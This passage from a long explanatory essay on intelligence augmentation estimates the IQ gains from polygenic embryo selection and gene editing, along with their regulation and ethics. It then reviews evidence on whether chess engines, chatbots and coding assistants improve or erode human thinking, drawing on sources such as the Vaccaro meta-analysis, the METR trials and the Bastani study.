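In that trial, as with iodised salt and the removal of lead, the people who gained most had been held back by something. Schooling fits this pattern less clearly. One study discussed in the 2018 meta-analysis suggested that weaker pupils gain more, but Cappellari and colleagues found larger gains among people from better-off families, perhaps because they were more likely to go on to demanding jobs. Even so, none of these methods has produced a person more capable than the most capable people who never used it.

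They can reach very large numbers of people, however, and a small gain for everybody can noticeably increase the number of people with high scores. In a country of 10 million people whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, about 13,500 people score above 145, which is 3 SDs above the mean. If everyone gained 3 points, measured on the old scale, 145 would be only 2.8 SDs above the new mean, and about 25,600 people would score above it, nearly twice as many as before.

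This depends heavily on people at the top gaining as much as everyone else. If the gain goes mainly to people at the bottom, scores bunch together. If the SD falls from 15 to 14 while the mean rises to 103, 145 is still 3 SDs above the mean, and the number of people above it does not change. That number also stays the same if the lowest-scoring quarter gain 12 points each and nobody else gains anything. The mean still rises by 3, but the highest scorer in that quarter reaches only about 102. Iodine falls between equal gains for everyone and gains only at the bottom. Some children in a deficient region would have been brilliant with enough iodine, so treating the whole region produces some extra people above 145 as well as many fewer with serious disabilities.

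Even in the most favourable case, the people who newly score above 145 previously scored between 142 and 145. The top scorer in the country moves from about 178 to 181. A three-point gain for all eight billion people would raise the expected number who reach Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 SDs above the mean from about 0.01 to 0.04. This is part of why he puts so little hope in weak methods.

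## What genetic selection and editing could add

Benson-Tilsen expects much larger gains from genetics. Twin studies attribute between 50 and 80 per cent of the variation in adult IQ to genes, and siblings raised together still differ by about 12 points on average. If parents could tell which of their embryos had the most favourable genes, they could choose that one. If scientists could also edit genes safely, parents would not be limited to the genes their embryos already had.

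### How researchers make a polygenic score

No single gene has much influence on intelligence. Thousands of variants each raise or lower it slightly, and a polygenic score adds up their estimated effects. Researchers estimate these effects with a genome-wide association study. They collect DNA and test results from several hundred thousand people and, at each of the many places where people's DNA commonly differs, check whether people with one version score slightly higher on average than people with the other.

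Everyone has two copies of each place, one from each parent, so a person can carry the higher-scoring version zero, one or two times. If *x* is that number and *w* is the estimated effect of one copy, her polygenic score is

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

with one term for each variant. Researchers then try the formula on people who were not in the original study. They usually report the share of the variation in test results that the score predicts, which is the square of its correlation with those results. A score that predicts 5 per cent has a correlation of 0.22, so someone one SD above average on the score has an expected IQ of only about 103.

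Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that predicted 4.3 per cent of the variation in intelligence among young Greek men. Larger samples improve prediction. When studies of years of schooling grew from about 300,000 people to 1.1 million, the share of variation that researchers could predict rose from 3.2 to 11 per cent. Public scores for intelligence have since reached roughly 10 per cent, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites one at just over 12. The highest recent figure is 16.4 per cent, for a commercial score, but outsiders cannot verify it because the developers keep the formula secret.

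Noisy tests account for part of the shortfall. Much of the data comes from UK Biobank, a study of half a million British volunteers, who answered 13 reasoning questions in a few minutes. When the same people take this test twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6. Parents care more about a child's ability than her result on one short test, and a genetic score predicts ability better than it predicts results on a noisy test. The usual way to estimate the score's correlation with ability is to divide its correlation with test results by 0.78, the square root of the test's reliability.

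### Siblings and ancestry

Parents choosing an embryo need to know how their possible children differ, but polygenic scores are worse at distinguishing siblings than strangers. If a variant happens to be common in a prosperous region with good schools, it will appear to raise intelligence even if it has no effect on the brain. But siblings grow up in the same region, so the variant doesn't help predict which of them will do better. Parents' genes can also distort the scores. A mother with variants that favour education may read to her children more, which benefits all of them, including those who didn't inherit the variants. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* gives both reasons for the lower accuracy within families.

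Developers can measure the loss by testing whether the sibling with the higher score also has the higher IQ. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that this check is especially important for companies that sell embryo selection. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, the correlation for the commercial score fell from 0.406 to 0.355, a fairly small loss. Other researchers have found larger ones.

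Scores also work best for people whose ancestry resembles that of the people in the original study, who were mostly European. Many of the variants in a score are only markers, which have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited along with a nearby variant that does. Which markers accompany which causal variants depends on a population's history. Among American children, the commercial score's effect was about a third weaker in African Americans than in European Americans, and about 40 per cent weaker in East Asian Americans, though the study included only 136 East Asian American children. Couples from these groups would gain correspondingly less from selection. The lower accuracy is not evidence about any group's average ability.

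### The gain from choosing an embryo

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and let the embryos grow for a few days. A laboratory can then take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and calculate its score. If the parents implant the embryo with the highest score instead of a random one, the expected gain in IQ is

gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × *s*

Here *i*(*n*) is the expected lead of the best of *n* embryos over their average, in SDs. For random draws from a bell curve, it is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The score's correlation with IQ among siblings is *r*. With an *r* of 0.355, only about a third of the embryo's lead on the score carries over to IQ. Multiplying by *s*, the SD of IQ among siblings, converts the result into IQ points. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so about half of the variance in IQ lies within families, and *s* is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6.

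With the commercial score, a couple with five embryos can therefore expect 1.16 × 0.355 × 10.6, or about 4.4 points. With ten embryos, they can expect 5.8.

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. An eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than the first ten, and usually by only a little. Going from ten embryos to twenty raises the expected gain from 5.8 to 7.0 points. A hundred would give 9.4 points and a thousand 12.2, only about twice as much as ten. Improving the score is more effective, because the gain is proportional to *r*. But *r* is the square root of the share of variation the score predicts, so doubling the gain requires predicting four times as much variation.

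Few couples have as many as ten embryos. Karavani and colleagues report that a cycle typically produces three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. When the woman is 40, about 60 per cent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant. If each transfer has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and parents with five embryos transfer them in order of score until one succeeds, *i* falls from 1.16 to about 0.79 and the gain falls from 4.4 points to 3.0.

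These gains are also averages, and any one family could do much better or worse. In an example by Karavani and colleagues, average parents use a better score than the one available in 2019 to choose among ten embryos. Karavani and colleagues assume that the score and the parents' IQs together capture everything that genes contribute. The selected child has an expected IQ of 106, but 95 per cent of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below 100.

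Because embryos would take years to grow up, Karavani and colleagues tested selection by genetic score on height in 28 large families whose children were already adults. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the family average. Genetic scores predict height much more accurately than IQ, so parents selecting for IQ can expect this kind of disappointment more often.

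### Why estimates range from 2.5 points to 11.5

Shulman and Bostrom estimated what embryo selection could do once scientists could predict intelligence well. They simulated ten million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 IQ points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work. Karavani and colleagues used an existing genetic score and found a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five.

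The formula accounts for nearly all of this difference. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predictable part of siblings' IQs has an SD of 7.5 points, which corresponds to perfect genetic prediction of a trait that is 50 per cent genetic. Half of the total IQ variance of 225 is then genetic, and half of that, 56.25, lies between siblings, which gives an SD of 7.5. Multiplying this by 1.54 gives 11.5 points.

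Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, puts the maximum lower. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he cites a large sibling study, which estimated that common variants account for only 14 per cent of the variation in IQ once the effects of family background are removed. A score based on common variants can't explain more than this, however many people researchers test, so he estimates that selecting among ten embryos could add at most about 6 points. For comparison, he notes that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by about 8 points on average.

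| Score | *r* among siblings | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public score used by Karavani and colleagues | 0.207 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Commercial score, as tested | 0.355 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Maximum in The Infinitesimal | 0.374 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Commercial score, corrected for the short test | 0.456 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Perfect prediction in Shulman and Bostrom | 0.707 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

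Comparing the corrected commercial score with Gusev's maximum, which it appears to exceed, is unfair because his figure includes no correction for imprecise tests. If the tests behind it were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, the 14 per cent would become 23, and ten embryos could yield nearly 8 points. Rare variants, which most current scores miss, could raise the maximum further. In *Embryo selection*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen estimated a maximum of 9 points for common variants, but he used studies of unrelated people, which have the family-background problem that Gusev tried to avoid.

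Companies' claims fall within this range. *How to Make Superbabies*, a LessWrong post, puts the benefit of Heliospect's service at 3 to 7 points, depending mainly on how many embryos a couple has. With an *r* of 0.4, three embryos would give 3.6 points and ten would give 6.5. The claim is plausible if the score is that accurate among siblings, but the upper end applies to couples with unusually many embryos. A gain of 3 to 7 points is about as much as a few years of schooling might add, and well short of strong augmentation.

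### Stronger forms of selection

Choosing once from five embryos uses very little of the genetic variation that two parents have. Iterated embryo selection would repeat the choice over several generations of cells in a laboratory. Shulman described it in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*. Scientists would pick the highest-scoring embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less.

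Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add 29 points if every round gained as much as the first. Later rounds would gain less, because the embryos become more alike and the markers gradually separate from the variants that matter. Scientists have made working eggs from stem cells in mice, but nobody has had a child this way. The EA Forum page reports a median forecast of 2033 for the first such birth. To avoid inbreeding, the process would probably have to start with many donors, so the child might be only slightly related to the couple who raised her.

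Another method would be to select chromosomes. A parent has two versions of each of 23 chromosomes and passes on one of each, usually a mixture of the two. If a laboratory could choose the better version every time, it would make 46 choices between two options for each child, instead of one choice among ten. If all the chromosomes matter equally, this would raise *i* from 1.54 to about 5.4. A couple would need more than ten million embryos to match that by ordinary selection. With the commercial score, the gain would be about 20 points. But nobody can yet take chosen chromosomes from several human cells and assemble them into a healthy egg or sperm.

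Benson-Tilsen also proposes repeating meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, in cultured cells and keeping the best cells each time. In the *Overview*, he estimates that this could move a genome, very roughly, more than 10 standard deviations up the score in a few months for $100,000, if scientists learn to induce meiosis in cells they can keep growing.

### Editing embryos and adults

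Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The usual tool is CRISPR, which guides an enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. Editing works best for diseases with a single genetic cause. Raising intelligence would take many more edits. If 10,000 equally common variants with equal effects explained half of the variation in IQ, replacing one copy of an unfavourable variant would add about 0.15 points, so a gain of 50 points would take more than 300 edits. In reality, some variants have larger effects than others, and editing those first would reduce the number.

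Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A marker is enough for choosing an embryo because the variant that affects the trait is usually inherited with it, but changing only the marker would achieve nothing. Each edit can damage DNA, at the intended site or elsewhere. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins after editing one gene in their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The changes did not match the natural variant he was trying to copy, and some cells apparently had different changes from others. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

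Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The editing machinery would have to get into a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons without provoking a dangerous immune reaction. The *Overview* gives an optimistic ceiling of 2 to 3 SDs (30 to 45 IQ points), limited because the edits would miss some cells and come too late for genes that act in childhood. Even the lower figure would be strong augmentation, but nobody has shown a gain of any size, so there is little reason to rely on this ceiling.

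### Testing the fifty-point estimate

Benson-Tilsen estimates that powerful selection would raise children's IQ by about 50 points. He assumes that it moves a genome up by 10 SDs on a polygenic score. The best score he cites predicts just over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of slightly more than a third. A third of 10 SDs is about 3.3 SDs, or about 50 points at 15 points per SD.

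The arithmetic is right, but the correlation comes from comparing unrelated people. If the correlation is lower within families by as much as the commercial score's was, the gain would be about 45 points. A public score that predicts 5 per cent of the variance would yield about 30, and the commercial score, corrected for the short test, would yield 68. If the effects are additive, 50 points is a reasonable estimate.

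A genome 10 SDs above the mean on such a score would be less strange than it sounds, although nobody has ever had one and there is reason to doubt that the effects would keep adding up that far. In the example with 10,000 variants, the average person carries 10,000 of a possible 20,000 favourable copies, and the SD is about 71, so someone 10 SDs above the mean would carry about 10,700. Each would be a common variant that millions of healthy people already carry.

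Animal breeding also offers some support. Commercial chickens now weigh about four times as much at eight weeks as chickens from the 1950s did, far outside the range the breeders started with. But Karavani and colleagues point out that selection for growth has given chickens serious health problems, and breeders can discard birds that turn out badly. The combined effect of 700 extra variants on a human brain might be harmful, or smaller than their separate effects suggest.

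Selection for IQ would also change other traits that share some of the same genes. Gusev, in The Infinitesimal, quotes genetic correlations with IQ of 0.21 for autism and −0.25 for conscientiousness. These hardly matter for an ordinary gain of 4 or 5 points, but they might for a gain of 50. If the traits are equally heritable, raising IQ by 50 points (3.3 SDs) would lower conscientiousness by about 0.8 SDs, enough to move an average child into roughly the bottom fifth. The underlying tendency to autism would rise by about 0.7 SDs, which could increase the share of children with autism from 2 per cent to nearly 9 per cent.

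These figures may be too pessimistic. Family background can distort genetic correlations just as it distorts scores, and the commercial developers found slightly fewer autistic traits among American children with higher scores. Parents could also select for several traits at once, though this would reduce the gain in IQ. Karavani and colleagues calculated that selecting equally for four unrelated traits improves each half as much as selecting for it alone. Trying much smaller changes first and seeing how the children develop would be sensible, but it would take decades.

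The most serious obstacle is that a cell with the right DNA may still be unable to develop into a baby. DNA carries chemical marks that help determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm each have their own pattern. Some genes normally work only from the mother's copy and others only from the father's, and errors in this system can cause severe disorders. Cells that have spent months in a laboratory may have the wrong marks. When scientists cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell, they made 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb. The *Overview* calls correcting these epigenetic marks the main bottleneck. Until somebody solves this problem, nobody can safely create a child with the genome that the 50 points refer to.

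Even then, as with any method that adds about 3 SDs, very few children of average parents would reach Benson-Tilsen's own target IQ of 205. Starting with exceptionally intelligent parents or using a more accurate polygenic score would improve the odds.

### What companies may sell

Parents can already buy embryo selection, the weakest of these methods. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, began advertising it for IQ and other traits in 2025, and other companies sell similar tests. Most of the industry concentrates on disease. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes scores for 17 diseases that the company has checked within families, and says the technology is ready for use. It also warns that customers can't interpret a company's results unless the company validates its scores and explains its methods.

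The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics stated in 2024 that clinics should not offer polygenic embryo testing at this stage, and the European Society of Human Genetics has called it unproven and unethical. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, also advises against routinely choosing embryos by such tests alone, because their long-term effect on children's health is unknown. These objections mainly concern screening for disease, where doctors at least agree on what they are trying to prevent.

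American federal law does not forbid selecting embryos for intelligence. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues reported that rules elsewhere were much tighter. Much of Europe allowed embryo testing only where there was a high risk of serious disease, and China and Israel did not permit selection for traits. Britain's fertility regulator approves tests condition by condition, and intelligence is not on its list. But a national ban on the test does little to stop couples who can send their embryos' genetic data abroad. In late 2025 *The Guardian* reported that British couples were asking their clinics for this data and sending it to an American company.

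Rules on germline editing are stricter. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. British law prohibits such pregnancies, and China made them a crime after the He case. In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Iterated selection would not require editing, but it would need eggs and sperm made in a laboratory, which many countries also restrict.

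### Ethical objections

The oldest objection comes from the history of eugenics, in which governments sterilised people they considered unfit. Supporters reply that parents would now choose, without state coercion. That difference is important, but it weakens if people come to think that parents have a duty to select. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life. In *A not so new eugenics*, Robert Sparrow observes that the case for enhancement "follows straightforwardly" for anyone who judges actions only by their consequences. The same reasoning could justify pressure on parents who refuse, so supporters who want to keep the choice free need another principle, such as a right to decide about one's own reproduction.

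Children can't consent to genetic selection or editing, but they don't consent to their genes in ordinary conception either. A child from a selected embryo can hardly complain that her parents should have chosen a different one, because then she would not exist. An edited embryo, however, would have become a child anyway, so if the edit gives that child epilepsy, somebody has harmed her. Benson-Tilsen suggests that scientists could also choose variants that make the child exceptionally healthy, but this would not protect her from mistakes in the procedure. There is therefore a good case for holding editing to much stricter safety standards than selection.

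Selection might also change how parents treat their children. A couple who paid $50,000 for a cleverer child may be less tolerant of a boy who hates school, and as the calculations show, many selected children will turn out no cleverer than average. This is not unique to genetics, since parents also put pressure on children after paying for private schools. Companies could reduce the risk by telling customers how wide the range of outcomes is. Karavani and colleagues suggest that regulators at least oversee companies' advertising, which seems worthwhile whether or not selection for IQ remains legal.

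Some people fear that each permitted use will lead to the next. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* describes how clinics first tested embryos for single-gene diseases, then for chromosome errors in infertility treatment, and in some places for sex. Limits can therefore loosen, though many countries still ban choosing a child's sex for social reasons. Public opinion is a restraint for now. In surveys cited on the EA Forum page, between 13 and 28 per cent of respondents approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and rose sharply afterwards. A few healthy, clever children might change people's minds in the same way, long before anyone knew how those children would fare as adults.

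## What computer tools and AI assistants add to human thinking

Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps people think without waiting for a child to grow up. They can give one to half of a group of doctors, pupils or programmers and compare the two halves the same week. The important questions are whether a person with the tool does better than both the person alone and the machine alone, and whether she is more or less capable once the tool is gone.

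For the comparison with the machine, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, use three measurements. *P*(H) is the person's performance, *P*(A) is the machine's, and *P*(H + A) is what they achieve together. Two differences follow:

augmentation = *P*(H + A) − *P*(H)

synergy = *P*(H + A) − the larger of *P*(H) and *P*(A)

Suppose that the small-town doctor alone diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly, her program alone diagnoses 90, and the two together diagnose 80. Augmentation is 10 because the doctor gets ten more cases right with the program than without it, and synergy is −10 because the two together get ten fewer right than the program alone.

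### Chess players and their engines

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov describes a match he played in León in 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster, could each consult a computer during the game. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with the computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov had been better at calculating tactics, which the computers now did for both players.

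In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, who were unusually good at getting their machines to analyze the right positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that when both players use computers, a weak player with a better process for using them could beat a strong one.

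Eight of these tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008, and teams of people and computers, known as centaurs, consistently won them. It is less clear how much better they were than engines alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, used a stronger engine from 2013 to compare 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines from the same years. The freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 engine's top-rated move. When Regan ranked the performances by the average size of their mistakes, however, the teams had slightly fewer than half of the best ones. Many of the engines that did well on this measure had played with longer time limits than the teams, so this ranking may understate what the people added.

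The people in centaur teams often contributed little of the chess themselves. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), they usually decided which program to trust when several disagreed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments and tournaments where engines played by themselves after people had chosen and tuned them. Once engines were involved, skill at working with them predicted success, and skill at ordinary chess no longer did. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related. This shows that people still affected which centaur won, but not that a centaur would beat the best engine.

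Engines have since become much stronger. TechSpot puts the rating of Stockfish, a leading engine, at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated *d* points lower can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points, or about 1 per cent for a gap of 800. This estimate is rough because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

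Correspondence chess is a good test of whether a careful person can still add anything to a chess engine, since players may use any engine and spend days or weeks on a move. The 32nd world championship ended in 2022 after more than two years. The winner, Jon Edwards, had two wins and fourteen draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from what must have been an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against someone who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding errors and forfeits like these, the other 120 games produced one win.

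In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards explains how recently this changed. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that engines had missed because at low depth it appears to lose a piece. By the championship final, he was looking for plans too long for an engine to foresee. In one game he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a single pawn. He then saw that the next stage would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would let his opponent claim a draw. Both sides have engines, so this doesn't prove that people contribute nothing to correspondence chess, but whatever they contribute is hardly ever enough to win.

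A simulation suggests why the advantage faded. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which learned entirely by playing against itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between them. At first the partners were about equally strong, with Maia alone scoring 40 per cent of the points against an opposing engine and Leela 35. Using a chess engine as the manager raised the team's score to 48 per cent. A manager with much deeper search raised it only to 50, although that manager would have scored 94 per cent playing alone. These engine managers evaluated each move as if they would play the rest of the game themselves, and didn't allow for the mistakes their weaker team would make later. With a manager trained only to learn when each partner did better, the team scored 54 per cent.

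Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger versions. The team's advantage over Leela alone shrank and then disappeared. An idealised manager that could simulate the opponent's replies still found a few moves where Maia, the weaker partner, made the better choice, but no realistic manager could reliably find them.

Software can now even choose between chess programs, a job people used to do. Marginal Revolution describes a system from Google DeepMind that combines up to ten versions of its chess program AlphaZero, each with a different strategy, and switches to another when one gets stuck. It plays better than AlphaZero alone.

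### Deciding and creating

The fullest comparison outside chess is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, just before chatbots became common. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (augmentation), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (no synergy).

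The result depended on the kind of task. When people had to choose between fixed options, such as whether a hotel review was fake, the person and machine together did 0.27 SDs worse than the better of the two alone. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 SDs better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea while the machine fills in the routine parts. The creative gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

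It mattered even more who was better to begin with. If the people were better than the AI, combining them added 0.46 SDs to the people's performance. If the AI was better, adding people cost it 0.54 SDs. One set of experiments shows both results with the same design and the same accuracy from the AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
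| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person had the final say. People who are good at identifying birds can probably tell when the AI has got one wrong, but people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

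These averages cover only the ways of working that researchers tested. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, and their results were slightly positive but very uncertain. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where combining them might help most. On the other hand, its latest experiments appeared only seven months after ChatGPT's release. AI has since become better than people at many more decisions, so people may now make the result worse more often.

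Newer medical trials fit this pattern. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written case histories to diagnose. Doctors who could use the chatbot GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors treated it like a search engine, so inexperience may partly explain why it helped them so little.

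Selin Everett and colleagues tried a better design in 2025, a system that compared its reasoning with the doctor's and showed where they agreed and differed. Doctors with the usual sources scored 75 per cent. Those who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's scored 82, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85. The AI alone scored 90, but the trial had only 70 doctors, too few to be sure of that lead. This design brought the doctors' scores most of the way up to the AI's, but not past it. With a real patient, somebody also has to notice the symptoms and ask about the patient's history. A written case already includes this information.

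Newer evidence on creative work is harder to interpret. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 Procter & Gamble employees develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without GPT-4. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This shows augmentation, but because nobody tested GPT-4 alone, the experiment can't show synergy, which would require people with GPT-4 to outperform GPT-4 alone as well. The same gap is common in chess research, where Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only seven of 84 recent studies examined synergy.

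### More code and more software

Engelbart wanted to augment programmers first, and companies selling AI have taken much the same approach. Programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

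Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They already knew the code very well, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting, and checking suggestions that they often rejected. A newcomer to the same projects might well have gained time. The study had so few developers that the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent.

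Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less, though a small slowdown was still possible in both groups. The trial had also become harder to run, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for that reason. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger than it estimated. It has been changing the trial's design in response to these problems.

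Speeding up one task speeds up only part of the work of producing software that people use. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. It had raised the number of releases (versions of a program published for others to use) by only about 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

This can happen when writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it is 36 per cent, a figure invented to fit, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the work for each release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 per cent of what it was, so the team can publish 30 per cent more releases. The other tasks then make up a larger share of the work. The same calculation shows the limit on how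 much time a machine could save Licklider.

Output is also a poor measure of thinking because it can rise while understanding falls. A developer who accepts everything the AI suggests may publish twice as much code while understanding less of her own program. Another might spend an hour questioning a chatbot about her design, realise that nobody needs the feature, and write nothing that day, although the tool has probably improved her thinking more than the first developer's. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to ask the developers to explain their programs, find a fault in them, or plan a change without help.

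### What people can do when the tool is gone

Chess players have long trained with computers and then competed without them. Chess computers reached different players at different times, which let Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) estimate how training with them affected players' results. It improved performance, mainly because the computers stood in for human training partners, who were scarce. But the computers didn't make the mistakes people typically make, so players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes.

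A more recent experiment tried to teach chess experts something no human knew. Schut and colleagues, whose work Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, searched AlphaZero's internal workings for ideas that were missing from human games and that a player could learn. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, and the grandmasters played similar positions better afterwards, without any help. The sample was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice with such positions. Still, the experiment is close to what Carter and Nielsen meant by cognitive transformation, and it tested whether the players had learned anything.

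For schoolchildren, a chatbot can have the opposite effect. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practise mathematics. Some pupils had only their notes and textbooks, some also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a tutoring version of it that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of the answer. In practice sessions, the plain chatbot raised marks by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent.

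All the pupils then took a test without help. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as pupils without AI, despite its very large benefit during practice. The pupils with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. Some of the harm may have come from wrong answers, since the plain chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but its accuracy might tempt pupils to copy even more.

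Other trials of AI tutors have had better results. Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another through an AI tutor, which used step-by-step solutions the researchers had written in advance. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. This was a demanding comparison because the classes used active teaching instead of lectures. But the trial covered only two lessons, and the students took the tests soon afterwards, so it didn't measure how much they remembered a term later.

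A World Bank trial in Nigeria reported a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations after six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot. The comparison group had no extra sessions, a weakness that also made brain training look effective. AI can also help teachers. Rose Wang and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 900 human tutors, some of whom had a program that suggested what to say next to a struggling child. Pupils whose tutors had the program were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than pupils whose tutors did not, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors.

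Adults who already have a skill may lose some of it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one growth that can become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent in the months afterwards.

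This is the most worrying result so far, because it concerns real patients and skilled doctors, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The doctors also did more examinations after they started using AI, which could have made them less careful, and the patients they examined without it may have been different. Even if AI caused the decline, nobody has shown whether a few weeks of practice would reverse it.

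The evidence is better for people who are still learning. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a randomised trial in which 52 programmers, mostly junior, used an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They then scored 50 per cent on a quiz about the library, against 67 per cent for those without AI. The quiz came immediately after a short task, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who uses AI every day for years.

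Most other claims that people are thinking less rest on weaker evidence. A 2025 survey of 319 office workers found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when using it. But people are poor judges of how much they think, and someone may sensibly think less about a task that AI does well.

### How one model can augment or automate

Both of Bastani's chatbots ran on GPT-4, but only one harmed learning. As with the two students and their essays, the effect depends on how much of the work the user leaves to the model, and also on when she sees its answer.

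In the Anthropic trial, programmers who handed the whole task to the AI assistant, or kept asking it to fix their errors, generally scored below 40 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked the same assistant to explain the ideas, or who requested code and then questioned it until they understood, scored 65 per cent or more, about as well as people without AI. The programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have learned more in any case. The pattern is still plausible, because people learn most from the steps they do themselves.

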